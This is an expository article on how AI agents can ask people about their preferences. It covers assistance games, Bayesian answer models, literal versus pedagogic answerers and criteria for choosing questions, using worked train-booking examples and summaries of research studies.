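# How an AI agent should ask people about their preferences

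## The problem of asking about preferences

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what someone values by asking them. It has become a problem for designers of AI agents, which are systems that act on a person's behalf, for example by booking a journey or writing a program. Such an agent nearly always starts work without knowing everything the person cares about, and the obvious remedy is to ask. But a question takes up the person's time, and they may find it hard to answer or may answer something slightly different from what the designer had in mind. They can also infer from the question how much the agent has understood. A theory of asking has to quantify these effects and weigh them against the harm of acting on a wrong guess.

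### Guessing, obeying and asking

An agent could try to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour instead of asking. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, which means finding the goals that would make a record of behaviour sensible. But behaviour fits too many goals. On AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan raised an extreme case with the researcher Rohin Shah, in which someone who pursues one set of preferences perfectly does exactly the same things as someone who has the opposite preferences and pursues them as badly as possible. Shah agreed that this is a real problem unless one adds further assumptions. The usual assumption, that people act roughly in their own interest, rules out the second explanation, but it can still leave several plausible ones. For example, a traveller who always takes the cheap train may care about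 money, or may never have found a fast one at a convenient hour.

Watching someone act efficiently is also a poor way for an agent to learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person making coffee while an agent watches. If the person makes it quickly and competently, the agent doesn't see where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate. It would be better for the person to explain the process and for the agent to ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol is for.

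The agent could instead do exactly as it is told. King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, is the standard example of how this can go wrong. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a smaller one. A designer writes a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) for a map of dirt, grass and a target square, and doesn't think of lava. On a new map with lava, an agent that optimises the reward as written can walk straight through it, because the reward doesn't penalise lava. A second agent treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, written with the first map in mind. Since that map had no lava, the reward doesn't show whether lava is good or bad, so the agent goes round it if it plans cautiously.

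Interpreting what a person wants has its own dangers, though. Hadfield-Menell also shows that an agent can improve on a person's own choices only by sometimes departing from their orders, and that it will keep making mistakes indefinitely if its model of their preferences leaves out something they care about. Asking can help because an answer can reveal preferences that were missing from both the person's past behaviour and the original instruction, at least if the question leaves room for them.

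*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that a question chosen only to reduce the agent's uncertainty may offer the person two options they can barely tell apart, and that an agent should not ask an unlimited number of questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI assistants, people rate a model's responses and training favours the ones they rate highly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that because this method rewards single responses, it also discourages the model from asking a clarifying question or hedging.

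### Preferences, beliefs and answers

The *preference parameters*, written θ, are the unknown quantities that determine how much the person values each outcome. θ may be one number, such as the weight given to money relative to time, or something far larger. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft building game, θ is the grid of blocks the person wants to end up with, and it has more than 10^400 possible values. They suggest that in a coding task, θ could be the set of tests the finished program should pass.

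The agent does not know θ. It holds a *belief* b(θ), a probability distribution over the possible values. A *query* q is any question that the agent puts to the person, whether it offers a choice between options or leaves the reply open. The *answer model* P(a | q, θ) is the agent's assumption about how likely each answer a is, given the query and the person's preferences. When an answer arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

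b′(θ) = P(a | q, θ) · b(θ) / Σ P(a | q, θ′) · b(θ′)

where the sum runs over every possible value θ′. Each candidate gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the answer, and the division makes the weights add up to one again. The rule works just as well if the "answer" is something the person does.

An example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, shows how much hangs on the answer model. Two toy blocks stand in a stack. The person will add one, then the agent will add one. The person wants either a squat shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.2 in squat, and the person, who does want the squat shape, puts a block at the side. A person working towards the squat shape would have to do that. A person working towards the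 tall one could equally well have started on top, so the answer model gives the move a probability of 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The new belief in squat is

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The agent still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top would not have helped the person either. Whenever the agent initially gives the squat shape a probability below one third, no move by the person can prevent the error, however competent they are. The error comes from the agent's answer model, in which people act without considering what the agent will infer, and not from its arithmetic.

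### The assistance game

What is missing from that answer model is that the two are working together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the situation its standard form, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and which most later writers call an *assistance game*. It has two players, the person and the agent. The definition lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, a rule for how actions change the state, a starting distribution over states and preferences, and a reward R(s, a_P, a_A; θ) that depends on the state s, the person's action a_P, the agent's action a_A and the person's preferences. The person knows θ and the agent does not, but both receive the same reward. If π_P and π_A are their strategies, the aim is to make

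J(π_P, π_A) = E[ Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_P,t, a_A,t; θ) ]

as large as possible, where E is the average over everything uncertain, t counts the time steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Nothing here instructs the person to teach or the agent to learn. Both pay off anyway, because an agent with a better estimate of θ earns more of the reward that they share. Nor does the agent take over the person's tastes: if it infers that someone wants coffee in the morning, the reward goes up when that person gets coffee.

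The definition assumes that θ exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being uncertain which utility function a person has is different from doubting that they have one at all. If some values cannot be measured on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, then the quantity the agent is estimating does not exist. The objection has little force when someone is choosing a train ticket, but more when they must weigh a career against a family, where further questions may never lead to a settled answer.

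The best-known result about these games is that people who act as if they were alone, each time doing what is immediately best, are in general not the best partners for an agent that is learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with a game in which a person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The agent watches, and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and at the start every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

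A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If they act as if alone, they make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. An agent that expects such behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5, so its average estimate becomes 0.25 and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person had made one of each, the same agent would have concluded that θ is 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore gains 4.1 afterwards by giving up 0.02 in the demonstration. In the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower limit, making only staples is worth 92(1 − θ) over both turns, which equals the 51 from making both items.

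The theorem shows only that such games exist, and in this one the average gain is small. Over all values of θ, the better strategy adds about 0.27 to a total of 69, because it changes the person's behaviour for only about 11 per cent of possible preferences. The authors also ran a simulation on a grid map with 500 random sets of preferences. The simulated person who acted as if alone typically went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, while the one who took the agent's learning into account would also visit the other good areas. The agent did better on every measure after the second kind of demonstration.

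Real people do something similar when they know that someone is learning from them. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants crossed a coloured grid to reach a goal. Some only had to get there, while others also had to show an observer what the colours were worth. An inference algorithm recovered those values better from the second group's routes. A person who acts or answers on their preferences alone is *literal*, and one who chooses what will teach the agent most is *pedagogic*. The difference appears even when people are still discovering their own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) found that doing better alone does not necessarily mean doing better with help.

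### Reading more than the words

A pedagogic person needs an agent that can take hints, as people do with each other all the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." Alan understands that she isn't going, even though she hasn't said so, because he assumes that she is answering his question and he knows that going to a party is not work. The philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to systematically study this difference between what a speaker says and what a speaker means. *Pragmatic reasoning* is inferring what someone means or wants from the fact that they chose these words and not others. If Alan had asked Barb what she was going to do today, the same reply would have meant only that she was going to work. The meaning of an answer depends on the question, which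 is a problem for any agent whose designer treats the two separately.

Pragmatic reasoning also helps the person with the blocks show which shape they want. Someone who wants the tall shape can start at the side or on top, but starting on top makes the goal clear, so a person who thinks about the agent's reaction will start there. The agent can then infer from a block at the side that the person wants the squat shape, whatever it believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games of this type the person loses nothing by signalling and one move is enough to reveal the preference. The proof covers the limiting case of a perfectly consistent person who has thought through how a literal agent would respond, which is a lot to expect of someone stacking blocks.

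*Optimal communication* is the pair of strategies, one for asking and one for answering, that gives the person the best expected outcome after subtracting the burden of asking and answering. This pair need not convey the most information. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) describes the agent's part as asking questions that will improve the result, and as few of them as possible. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, also use the best joint strategy as the benchmark for a person and an agent who interact repeatedly. They prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63 per cent of that strategy's reward. Coordination is another obstacle. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede, the best pair is what the person and the agent could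 achieve if they agreed on their strategies in advance, which someone who has just opened a booking app has not done.

### Booking a train

Suppose an agent has to book a train for someone. The agent does not know two things about the person's preferences and treats them as independent.

| | Agent's belief | Cost to the person if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | cheap 0.8, fast 0.2 | 10 |
| Seat | window 0.5, aisle 0.5 | 1 |

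Here θ has four possible values, one for each combination of fare and seat. Each question adds a loss of 1 unit for the interruption and the effort of replying. An agent that asks nothing will book the cheap fare, which is wrong with probability 0.2, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Either seat is wrong with probability 0.5, which adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Four fifths of the total expected loss of 2.5 units comes from the fare, although the agent is much less certain about the seat.

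If the agent asks "Cheap or fast?", it learns about θ from the answer, but the person also learns from the question that the fare is still undecided and that the agent will decide it based on price and speed. Ho and Griffiths make the general point that people change their behaviour in response to a system, so its designer has to consider how people will interpret the system as well as how it will interpret them.

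A designer can also have the agent deliberately give people information when it asks a question. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gave people an explanation with each query that directed their attention to the features the agent was unsure about. In the paper's user study, adding explanations and aiming queries at those features each significantly improved what the agent learned, and each made the other more effective. Without an explanation, the person has to guess why the agent is asking. A traveller asked only "Window or aisle?" may well assume that the fare is settled and never mention their noon meeting.

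## Modelling how a person answers

An agent cannot judge how useful a question would be until it has some idea of how the person might answer and what each answer would mean. The answer model P(a | q, θ) provides both, so a designer has to choose it first. The agent uses the model to pick the question and then to interpret the answer, so a mistake in it affects both steps.

### The noisy choice model

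The simplest answer model has the person always pick the option they value most. One slip can then ruin the agent's belief for good, since Bayes' rule gives zero weight to any θ that made the answer impossible. Most designers therefore use the *noisy choice model*, in which people usually pick the better option but may pick any of them:

P(a | q, θ) = exp(β · R(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · R(a′; θ))

R(a; θ) is the value of option a to someone with preferences θ, and the sum runs over all the options in the query. The *rationality parameter* β controls the noise in the person's choices. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. Many papers call this the Boltzmann model or, when there are two options, the Bradley-Terry model.

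In the train example, the wrong fare costs the person 10 units and the wrong seat costs 1. The formula gives these probabilities that they name the option they really prefer:

| | Difference in value | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.88 |
| Seat | 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to the person preferring "fast", and the person answers "fast". That probability rises to 0.9998 with β = 1, but only to 0.65 with β = 0.2, because most travellers want the cheap fare and some of them will say "fast" by mistake. Only the product of β and R affects the prediction, so an agent cannot learn the two separately from choices alone, and a designer who fixes β also fixes the units of value.

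*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes theoretical work by Skalse and Abate that supports modelling people's choices as somewhat noisy. They found that an agent that assumes optimal behaviour has no protection against errors in that assumption, while the noisy choice model tolerates quite a range of errors.

The formula still leaves out a lot. Merker and colleagues note that it ignores attention, so they give each feature its own β in each query. For example, a question that directs the person to the price can have a high β for price and a low one for legroom. The agent assumes these values rather than measuring the person's attention.

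R may also be the wrong quantity for predicting a person's answers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a delivery task in which researchers assigned dollar values to outcomes. When participants compared two stretches of driving, their choices seemed to depend less on the money earned than on regret, meaning how far each stretch fell short of the best possible driving.

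A person who must choose between two options also cannot say that they see no difference. *Asking Easy Questions* adds an "About Equal" answer and a parameter δ for the smallest difference the person notices. If Δ is the value of option A minus that of option B, then with β = 1

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − Δ))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + Δ))

P(equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

With δ = 1, the setting in the paper's simulations, the traveller names the seat they prefer with probability 0.50, the seat they like less with probability 0.12 and "about equal" with probability 0.38. Without the "about equal" option, they would name the seat they like less with probability 0.27. The option also consistently reduced wrong answers in the simulations, but the paper's study with real people did not offer it.

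When a person answers "about equal", the agent learns that the difference is small. "I don't know" may instead mean, for example, that the traveller hasn't found out when their meeting starts. If people are equally likely to give that reply whatever their preferences, its probability cancels out of Bayes' rule and the agent's belief doesn't change. So it makes sense to offer the two answers separately, as the delivery study did with "same" and "can't tell".

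### Literal and pedagogic people

The noisy choice model describes a literal person. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, extend it to describe a pedagogic person. They work out what an agent that takes the person literally would conclude from each possible action, then model the person as more likely to choose actions that would lead this agent to the truth.

Suppose the agent offers two trains that are identical except that one has a quiet coach. Half of all travellers need quiet and half don't mind. Ignoring mistakes, someone who needs quiet always chooses the quiet train, and a literal person who doesn't mind chooses at random. If the person chooses the quiet train, the agent's probability that they need quiet rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If they choose the other train, it falls to 0.

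A pedagogic person who doesn't mind can anticipate what the agent would infer from their choice. The agent would assign a probability of 1/3 to their not minding if they took the quiet train, and 1 if they took the other train. If they choose in proportion to these probabilities, they take the quiet train with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25.

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
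| Chooses the quiet train if they need quiet | 1 | 1 |
| Chooses the quiet train if they don't mind | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Agent's belief that they need quiet, after that choice | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The same answer therefore justifies a stronger conclusion if the person is teaching. Whether or not they are, the conclusion depends on which options the agent thinks they had. If the traveller's screen never showed the other train, choosing the quiet one is no evidence that they need quiet. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of feedback, including spoken instructions and switching the agent off, as noisy choices from a set of options. Pragmatic reasoning follows, because the agent has to consider what else the person could have said.

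### What a mismatch costs

An agent usually doesn't know whether a person is teaching it. If it wrongly assumes that they are, it reads too much into their answers, and if it wrongly assumes that they aren't, it reads too little. Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where both players receive the same payoff, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. The agent assumes teaching and the person teaches.
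2. The agent assumes a literal person and the person teaches.
3. The agent assumes a literal person and the person is literal.
4. The agent assumes teaching and the person is literal.

Adjacent combinations in the list can tie. The ranking holds because an agent with the right assumption makes the best possible response to the person, so 1 is at least as good as 2, and 3 is at least as good as 4. By definition, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one when the agent takes them literally, so 2 is at least as good as 3. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) tries to reach the top combination.

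The differences can be large enough to change the agent's decision. Suppose it must decide whether to pay a surcharge of 3 units for a quiet coach on the return journey, and someone who needs quiet would lose 4 units without one. The agent should pay if it believes the probability that the person needs quiet is above 0.75. An agent that assumes the person answers literally never reaches that probability, whereas one that assumes the person chooses answers to teach it will pay whenever the person chose the quiet train.

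| Expected loss | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent assumes a literal person | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Agent assumes a pedagogic person | 2.25 | 1.875 |

If the agent assumes that a traveller is teaching, it saves 0.125 units when it is right and wastes 0.25 when it is wrong, so the assumption helps on average only if more than two thirds of travellers teach. The theorem ranks the four outcomes but doesn't give their sizes, and a designer needs both the sizes and a rough estimate of how many people teach.

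Milli and Dragan tested their argument on routes that 60 people had taken in a coloured-grid task like the one Ho and Griffiths describe. Each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a two-point penalty, so the agent had to choose between eight possible sets of preferences. As in that experiment, only some participants had to teach, and they also earned the points of a learner who saw their route. As the theorem predicts, the agent did significantly worse when it assumed that literal people were teaching than when it took teachers literally. But even with people who were trying to teach, taking them literally worked slightly better than assuming they were teaching, though the difference was not significant.

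The theory doesn't predict that last result, and it disappeared when Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly. Real teachers were less consistent. The pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0 per cent of the people asked to teach, while the literal model fitted better for 89.7 per cent of the others. When they simulated a population in which 70 per cent taught, the accuracy of the agent that assumed teaching fell to 90 per cent, and the literal agent's hardly changed. They acknowledge that this drop is too small to explain the whole result, and attribute the rest to unknown ways in which people depart from the model. The evidence also comes from one set of routes on a grid, and people may behave differently when they answer a question.

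A better description of people would not necessarily help. Milli and Dragan construct an example with nine observations in which one model predicts the behaviour four times better than another but is worse at recovering the preferences behind it. The better predictor gives an ambiguous action the same probability under both sets of preferences, so the agent learns nothing from it. The worse predictor exaggerates how often one group takes that action, and the exaggeration happens to push the agent towards the right answer. The probabilities that the two models give to the true preferences multiply to 0.125 and 0.148. (The paper prints a smaller second figure, but its own tables give 0.148.)

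Later results are more favourable to pragmatic agents. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), a pragmatic model learned significantly more from people's comments than a literal one. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), simulated pragmatic learners scored 61.3 per cent with a teacher who made no effort to teach, while literal learners scored 30.9 per cent. In two other sets of results, the advantage was about 7 points and less than 1 point. These results don't refute the theorem, because it requires the literal agent to respond as well as possible to a literal person, and a literal learner that scores 30 points below another with the same teacher is clearly not doing that.

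Lazarski and Fernández Fisac object that a pragmatic agent gives the person more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In their blocks example, if the agent starts with a belief of 0.2 that the person wants the squat shape, a literal agent is wrong 20 per cent of the time. A pragmatic agent with a literal person is wrong 40 per cent of the time, because half of those who want the tall shape also start at the side. But anyone who knows how the pragmatic agent will interpret the move can get either shape. The paper had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many people would work this out.

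### What people leave out

When people explain a choice in their own words, an agent can also learn from what they don't mention. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred, which they preferred on each feature, and which features mattered. If someone mentions only colour and shape, the agent assumes that weight made no difference. It can then swap the two mushrooms' weights, keep the person's answer and add the new comparison to its training data. If only one of six features matters, a single answer can yield up to 31 extra comparisons.

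In simulations, agents that used both the feature questions and the swaps needed fewer examples than agents that learned only from people's choices between mushrooms. The advantage was largest when few features mattered. It also appeared in a flight-booking task with eight features, where the language model GPT-4 picked out the relevant features from real people's descriptions of 20 sets of preferences.

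The researchers then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of query, who each answered 30 queries. The agent again learned best from the queries that included a description. People who gave descriptions did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The participants also worked from preferences the researchers had given them, so they always knew which features mattered.

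The agent's assumption about what silence means is also an answer model, and a strong one. Suppose that a feature is equally likely to matter or not, and that people mention it 90 per cent of the time if it matters and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If a person doesn't mention the feature, there is a 10 per cent chance that it matters to them. If people mention only 60 per cent of what matters to them, that chance rises to 31 per cent. The traveller who never mentions their noon meeting is an example of someone leaving out something that matters. Peng and colleagues limit the resulting error by assuming only that an unmentioned feature was irrelevant to that particular comparison, not that the person never cares about it.

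### Instructions and descriptions

People can tell an agent what to do, as in "Book the 9.15", or what they care about, as in "I'd pay extra not to change trains." Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, model the choice between the two with a number H, which is how many decisions the agent will make after hearing the message. The value of a message is

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

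where U_present is the reward it brings in the current decision and U_future is the average reward it brings in later, unknown ones. An instruction is best when H = 1, but it may be useless tomorrow if the 9.15 isn't running. A description carries over, so it becomes more valuable as H grows.

In the experiment, participants played mushroom guides and sent messages to tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches. The guide could see only one patch and didn't know what would be growing in the others. A message either named a mushroom to pick or gave the value of one feature, such as a colour. Ninety-nine people produced 2,772 messages. As the model predicts, they preferred instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. The researchers then compared five ways for an agent to interpret the messages:

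| How the agent interprets a message | Average reward in later decisions |
|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes the guide had one decision in mind | 0.83 |
| Assumes the guide had four decisions in mind | 0.91 |
| Knows the true number | 0.93 |
| Infers the number from the message | 0.94 |

This is the most practical reply to Milli and Dragan, because the agent doesn't have to assume how much the person is trying to teach. It can infer this, since an instruction suggests that the guide is thinking about one patch and a description suggests that they are thinking further ahead. Inferring how far ahead the guide was thinking even worked better than knowing it, by a small but significant margin. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to people not following the theory exactly.

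The comparison with the literal agent makes the other agents look somewhat better than they should. The literal agent obeys an instruction if it can and otherwise picks at random, so it learns nothing about the guide's preferences, unlike Milli and Dragan's literal agent, which infers preferences from what people do. The nearest equivalent to their agent here is probably the one that assumes one decision, and inferring the number of decisions still improves on it by 0.11.

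All of the benefit came from instructions, where the inferring agent gained 0.42 over the literal one, while with descriptions it lost 0.07. The model assumes guides will say whatever brings the tourist the highest reward, even if that means calling a feature worth +1 a +2. Participants nearly always told the truth, so the agent discounted statements it should have believed.

### Signs of a wrong answer model

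One possible sign of a wrong answer model is that later answers keep contradicting the agent's confident beliefs. Suppose an agent assumes β = 1 and asks about the fare for the same journey twice. The answer "cheap" raises its belief in the cheap fare from 0.8 to 0.99999, and the answer "fast" then returns it to 0.8. The agent should expect that pair of answers about once in 22,000 cases if β = 1, but about once in ten if β = 0.2. One reversal is more than 2,000 times as likely under the lower value, but an agent with a fixed β can't learn from this that the lower value is more plausible, so its belief will keep swinging between extremes. The agent can avoid this by keeping a belief about β as well as θ.

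Designers can run a similar check by recording the probability the agent assigned to each answer before hearing it. If the agent was 95 per cent sure of each of 20 answers, it should have been wrong about once. If that confidence was justified, it would be wrong five or more times in only about one in 400 such runs.

Sometimes no value of θ explains what the person does. A traveller who rejects the cheap train and then the fast one may want space for a bicycle, which the designer never included in θ. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) argues that even agents that carefully track their uncertainty fail here, because they assume that one of their hypotheses is correct. In the paper's method, the agent estimates β afresh from each correction. If a correction looks irrational under every hypothesis, the agent lowers its estimate of β and learns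 less from that correction. In a study where people physically corrected a robot arm, this reduced how much the robot learned by mistake.

Errors people make consistently are harder to detect because they produce no contradictions. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who heads for a small reward nearby because they don't see a larger one further off. An agent that assumes noisy choice concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same, and it becomes more confident each time the person repeats the choice. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes an answer model that allows for consistent errors like this, and it predicted people's behaviour better than the noisy choice model.

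How accurate a model of how a person answers must be depends on the kind of error it makes. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small worst-case bias in the model can make the inferred preferences arbitrarily wrong. They also show that, under reasonable conditions, the error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model reliably helps.

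Good predictions don't guarantee good inferences, so a designer also needs to test the agent on people whose preferences are already known. Milli and Dragan, Peng and colleagues, and Sumers and colleagues all assigned preferences to their participants and compared them with what the agent inferred. Such a test can expose a consistent error that the agent would never detect in use, but people working from a list of values may answer more carefully than they would about their own journey.

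## Choosing which question to ask

With an answer model, an agent can compare questions before it asks any of them. The usual procedure is:

1. List some candidate questions.
2. Predict how likely the person is to give each possible answer.
3. Work out what the agent would believe after each answer.
4. Score each question by averaging over its answers.
5. Ask the question with the highest score, update on the real answer and start again.

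In step 2, the agent averages the answer model over its belief: P(a | q) = Σ b(θ) · P(a | q, θ), summing over every possible θ. In step 3, it applies Bayes' rule to an answer the person hasn't given yet. Designers disagree mainly about the score in step 4.

### Three scores

*Volume removal* measures how much of its belief the agent expects to discard. Before Bayes' rule rescales the weights so that they add up to one, an answer a shrinks their total from 1 to P(a | q). Averaged over the answers, the loss is

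VR(q) = Σ P(a | q) · (1 − P(a | q)) = 1 − Σ P(a | q)²

This is highest when the agent has no idea which answer it will hear.

*Expected information gain* measures how much less uncertain about θ the agent expects to be. The uncertainty in a belief is its entropy, H(b) = −Σ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ), which is 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. If b_a is the belief after answer a, then

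EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(a | q) · H(b_a)

A question can score well here even if nothing the agent learns from it would change what the agent does.

*Expected value of information* counts only the effect on the agent's decision. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, define it as

EVOI(q) = Σ P(a | q) · V(b_a) − V(b)

where V(b) is the expected value to the person of the best decision the agent can make with belief b. If the agent would do the same thing after every answer, the question is worth nothing.

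In the train example, the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the person wanting the cheap fare and has no idea which seat they want. The wrong fare would make the person worse off by 10 units, and the wrong seat by 1.

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Value of information (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat, answers always right | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Fare, answers always right | 0.32 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
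| Fare, answers right 90% of the time | 0.38 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Choice between two identical trains | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

If the answers are always right, the seat question removes one bit of uncertainty. The fare question removes only 0.72 bits because the agent could already guess the answer. But the fare question prevents an expected loss of 2 units, compared with 0.5 for the seat question. An agent that can ask only one question will therefore ask about the seat if it maximises information and about the fare if it maximises value.

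If the person gives the right answer about the fare only 90 per cent of the time, the probability that they say "cheap" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability that they prefer the fast fare is 0.03 if they say "cheap" and 0.69 if they say "fast". The agent therefore books whichever fare they name and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, which reduces the expected loss from 2 units to 1. If answers are right less than 80 per cent of the time, the agent books the cheap fare whatever the person says. At exactly 80 per cent, asking still provides 0.18 bits of information but doesn't reduce the expected loss.

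Value of information is the better score for a single decision when the designer knows how bad each mistake would be. It is also measured in the same units as the burden of asking, so the agent can compare the two when deciding whether to ask at all. But a designer who can't say how bad each mistake would be can't calculate it, and an agent that looks only one question ahead can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the agent has two differently worded questions about the fare, and the person answers each correctly 75 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes. After one "fast" answer, the agent still gives the cheap fare a 57 per cent chance of being the one the person prefers and books it, so either question alone is worth nothing. After two "fast" answers, it gives the fast fare a 69 per cent chance and switches, so the pair is worth 0.625 units. An agent that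 values one question at a time would never ask either. An agent that maximises information might ask both, because the first question has an information gain of 0.12 bits.

### Questions that nobody can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* gives the example of an agent learning how fast it should move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1, because that splits the range in half, but few people could tell the difference. The paper proves that a choice between identical options scores highest under volume removal, since the agent can't predict which one the person will pick. It argues that volume removal has worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually ends at a different one.

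The fare question shows the same fault in a milder form. Its volume removal score rises from 0.32 to 0.38 when the person starts making mistakes, because the mistakes make the answer harder to predict.

Information gain doesn't have this problem, as one can see by writing it another way:

EIG(q) = H(a | q) − Σ b(θ) · H(a | q, θ)

H(a | q) measures how unpredictable the answer is to the agent now. The sum measures how unpredictable the answer would still be if the agent knew the person's preferences. With two identical trains, both quantities are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. With the unreliable fare answers, they are 0.83 and 0.47 bits. In the noisy choice model, if the agent knows a person's preferences, their answer is unpredictable only when they value the options nearly equally. Subtracting the sum therefore favours questions that people can answer confidently whatever their preferences.

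The subtraction also removes uncertainty that is unrelated to the preferences the agent wants to learn. *BED-LLM* (2025) gives the example of an agent that wants to know someone's taste in films and asks about their favourite ice cream. The person can answer easily and the agent can't predict what they will say, but knowing their taste in films wouldn't make the answer any more predictable, so the information gain is zero. The paper points out that earlier methods often left out the subtraction, assuming that preferences fully determine the answer, even though leaving it out saves no meaningful amount of computing.

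The link between information gain and easy questions also weakens as the agent learns. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to value an hour at £10 or £30, and the agent asks whether they would pay £20 to save an hour. With β = 0.2 per pound, they answer correctly 88 per cent of the time, and the answer gives the agent 0.47 bits of information. Once the agent has narrowed the value to £19 or £21, they answer the same question correctly only 55 per cent of the time, and it gives 0.007 bits. Asking whether they would pay £10 would be much easier for them but would give only 0.003 bits, so an agent that maximises information gain would still ask the £20 question.

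*QUIVER* (2026), which proposes a method for balancing several objectives, makes the opposite mistake by stating that a comparison carries no information when the person is nearly indifferent. That is true if the choice is between two trains that are almost the same. But if one train is much cheaper and the other much faster, then under the noisy choice model the agent learns most about the trade-off from an answer when the person is close to indifferent.

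### Tests with simulated and real people

The simulations in *Asking Easy Questions* covered four tasks: an abstract control problem, driving a car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. For each task the researchers drew 100 random sets of preferences and let the agent choose from 500,000 candidate comparisons. Information gain learned the preferences significantly faster on all four. It also led to fewer wrong answers per run when the simulated person had to pick one of the two options:

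| Task | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Control problem | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Tossing | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Robot arm | 5.1 | 3.5 |

By this measure, however, information gain was only slightly better than choosing questions at random. So the table is better evidence that the volume removal questions were hard than that the others were easy. The simulated people also answered according to the same model the agent used, which real people don't do.

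In the studies with real people, 15 participants answered questions about driving and tossing, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen them. Participants rated the information gain questions as significantly easier on all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also said significantly less often that they couldn't tell the options apart. The driving and tossing participants then compared the two final behaviours the agent had learned, one from each set of questions, and significantly preferred the one learned through information gain. This is better evidence than the simulations because the participants judged the result by their own preferences. But the studies compared information gain only with volume removal, which has a known fault.

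*Asking Easy Questions* stated that picking the most informative question each time comes provably close to the best possible series of questions. The researchers later withdrew this claim in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021). They say there is no such guarantee, because an answer can make a later question more useful. For example, asking where someone would like to keep a pushchair is almost pointless until they say they are travelling with a baby.

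### Results from 2025 and 2026

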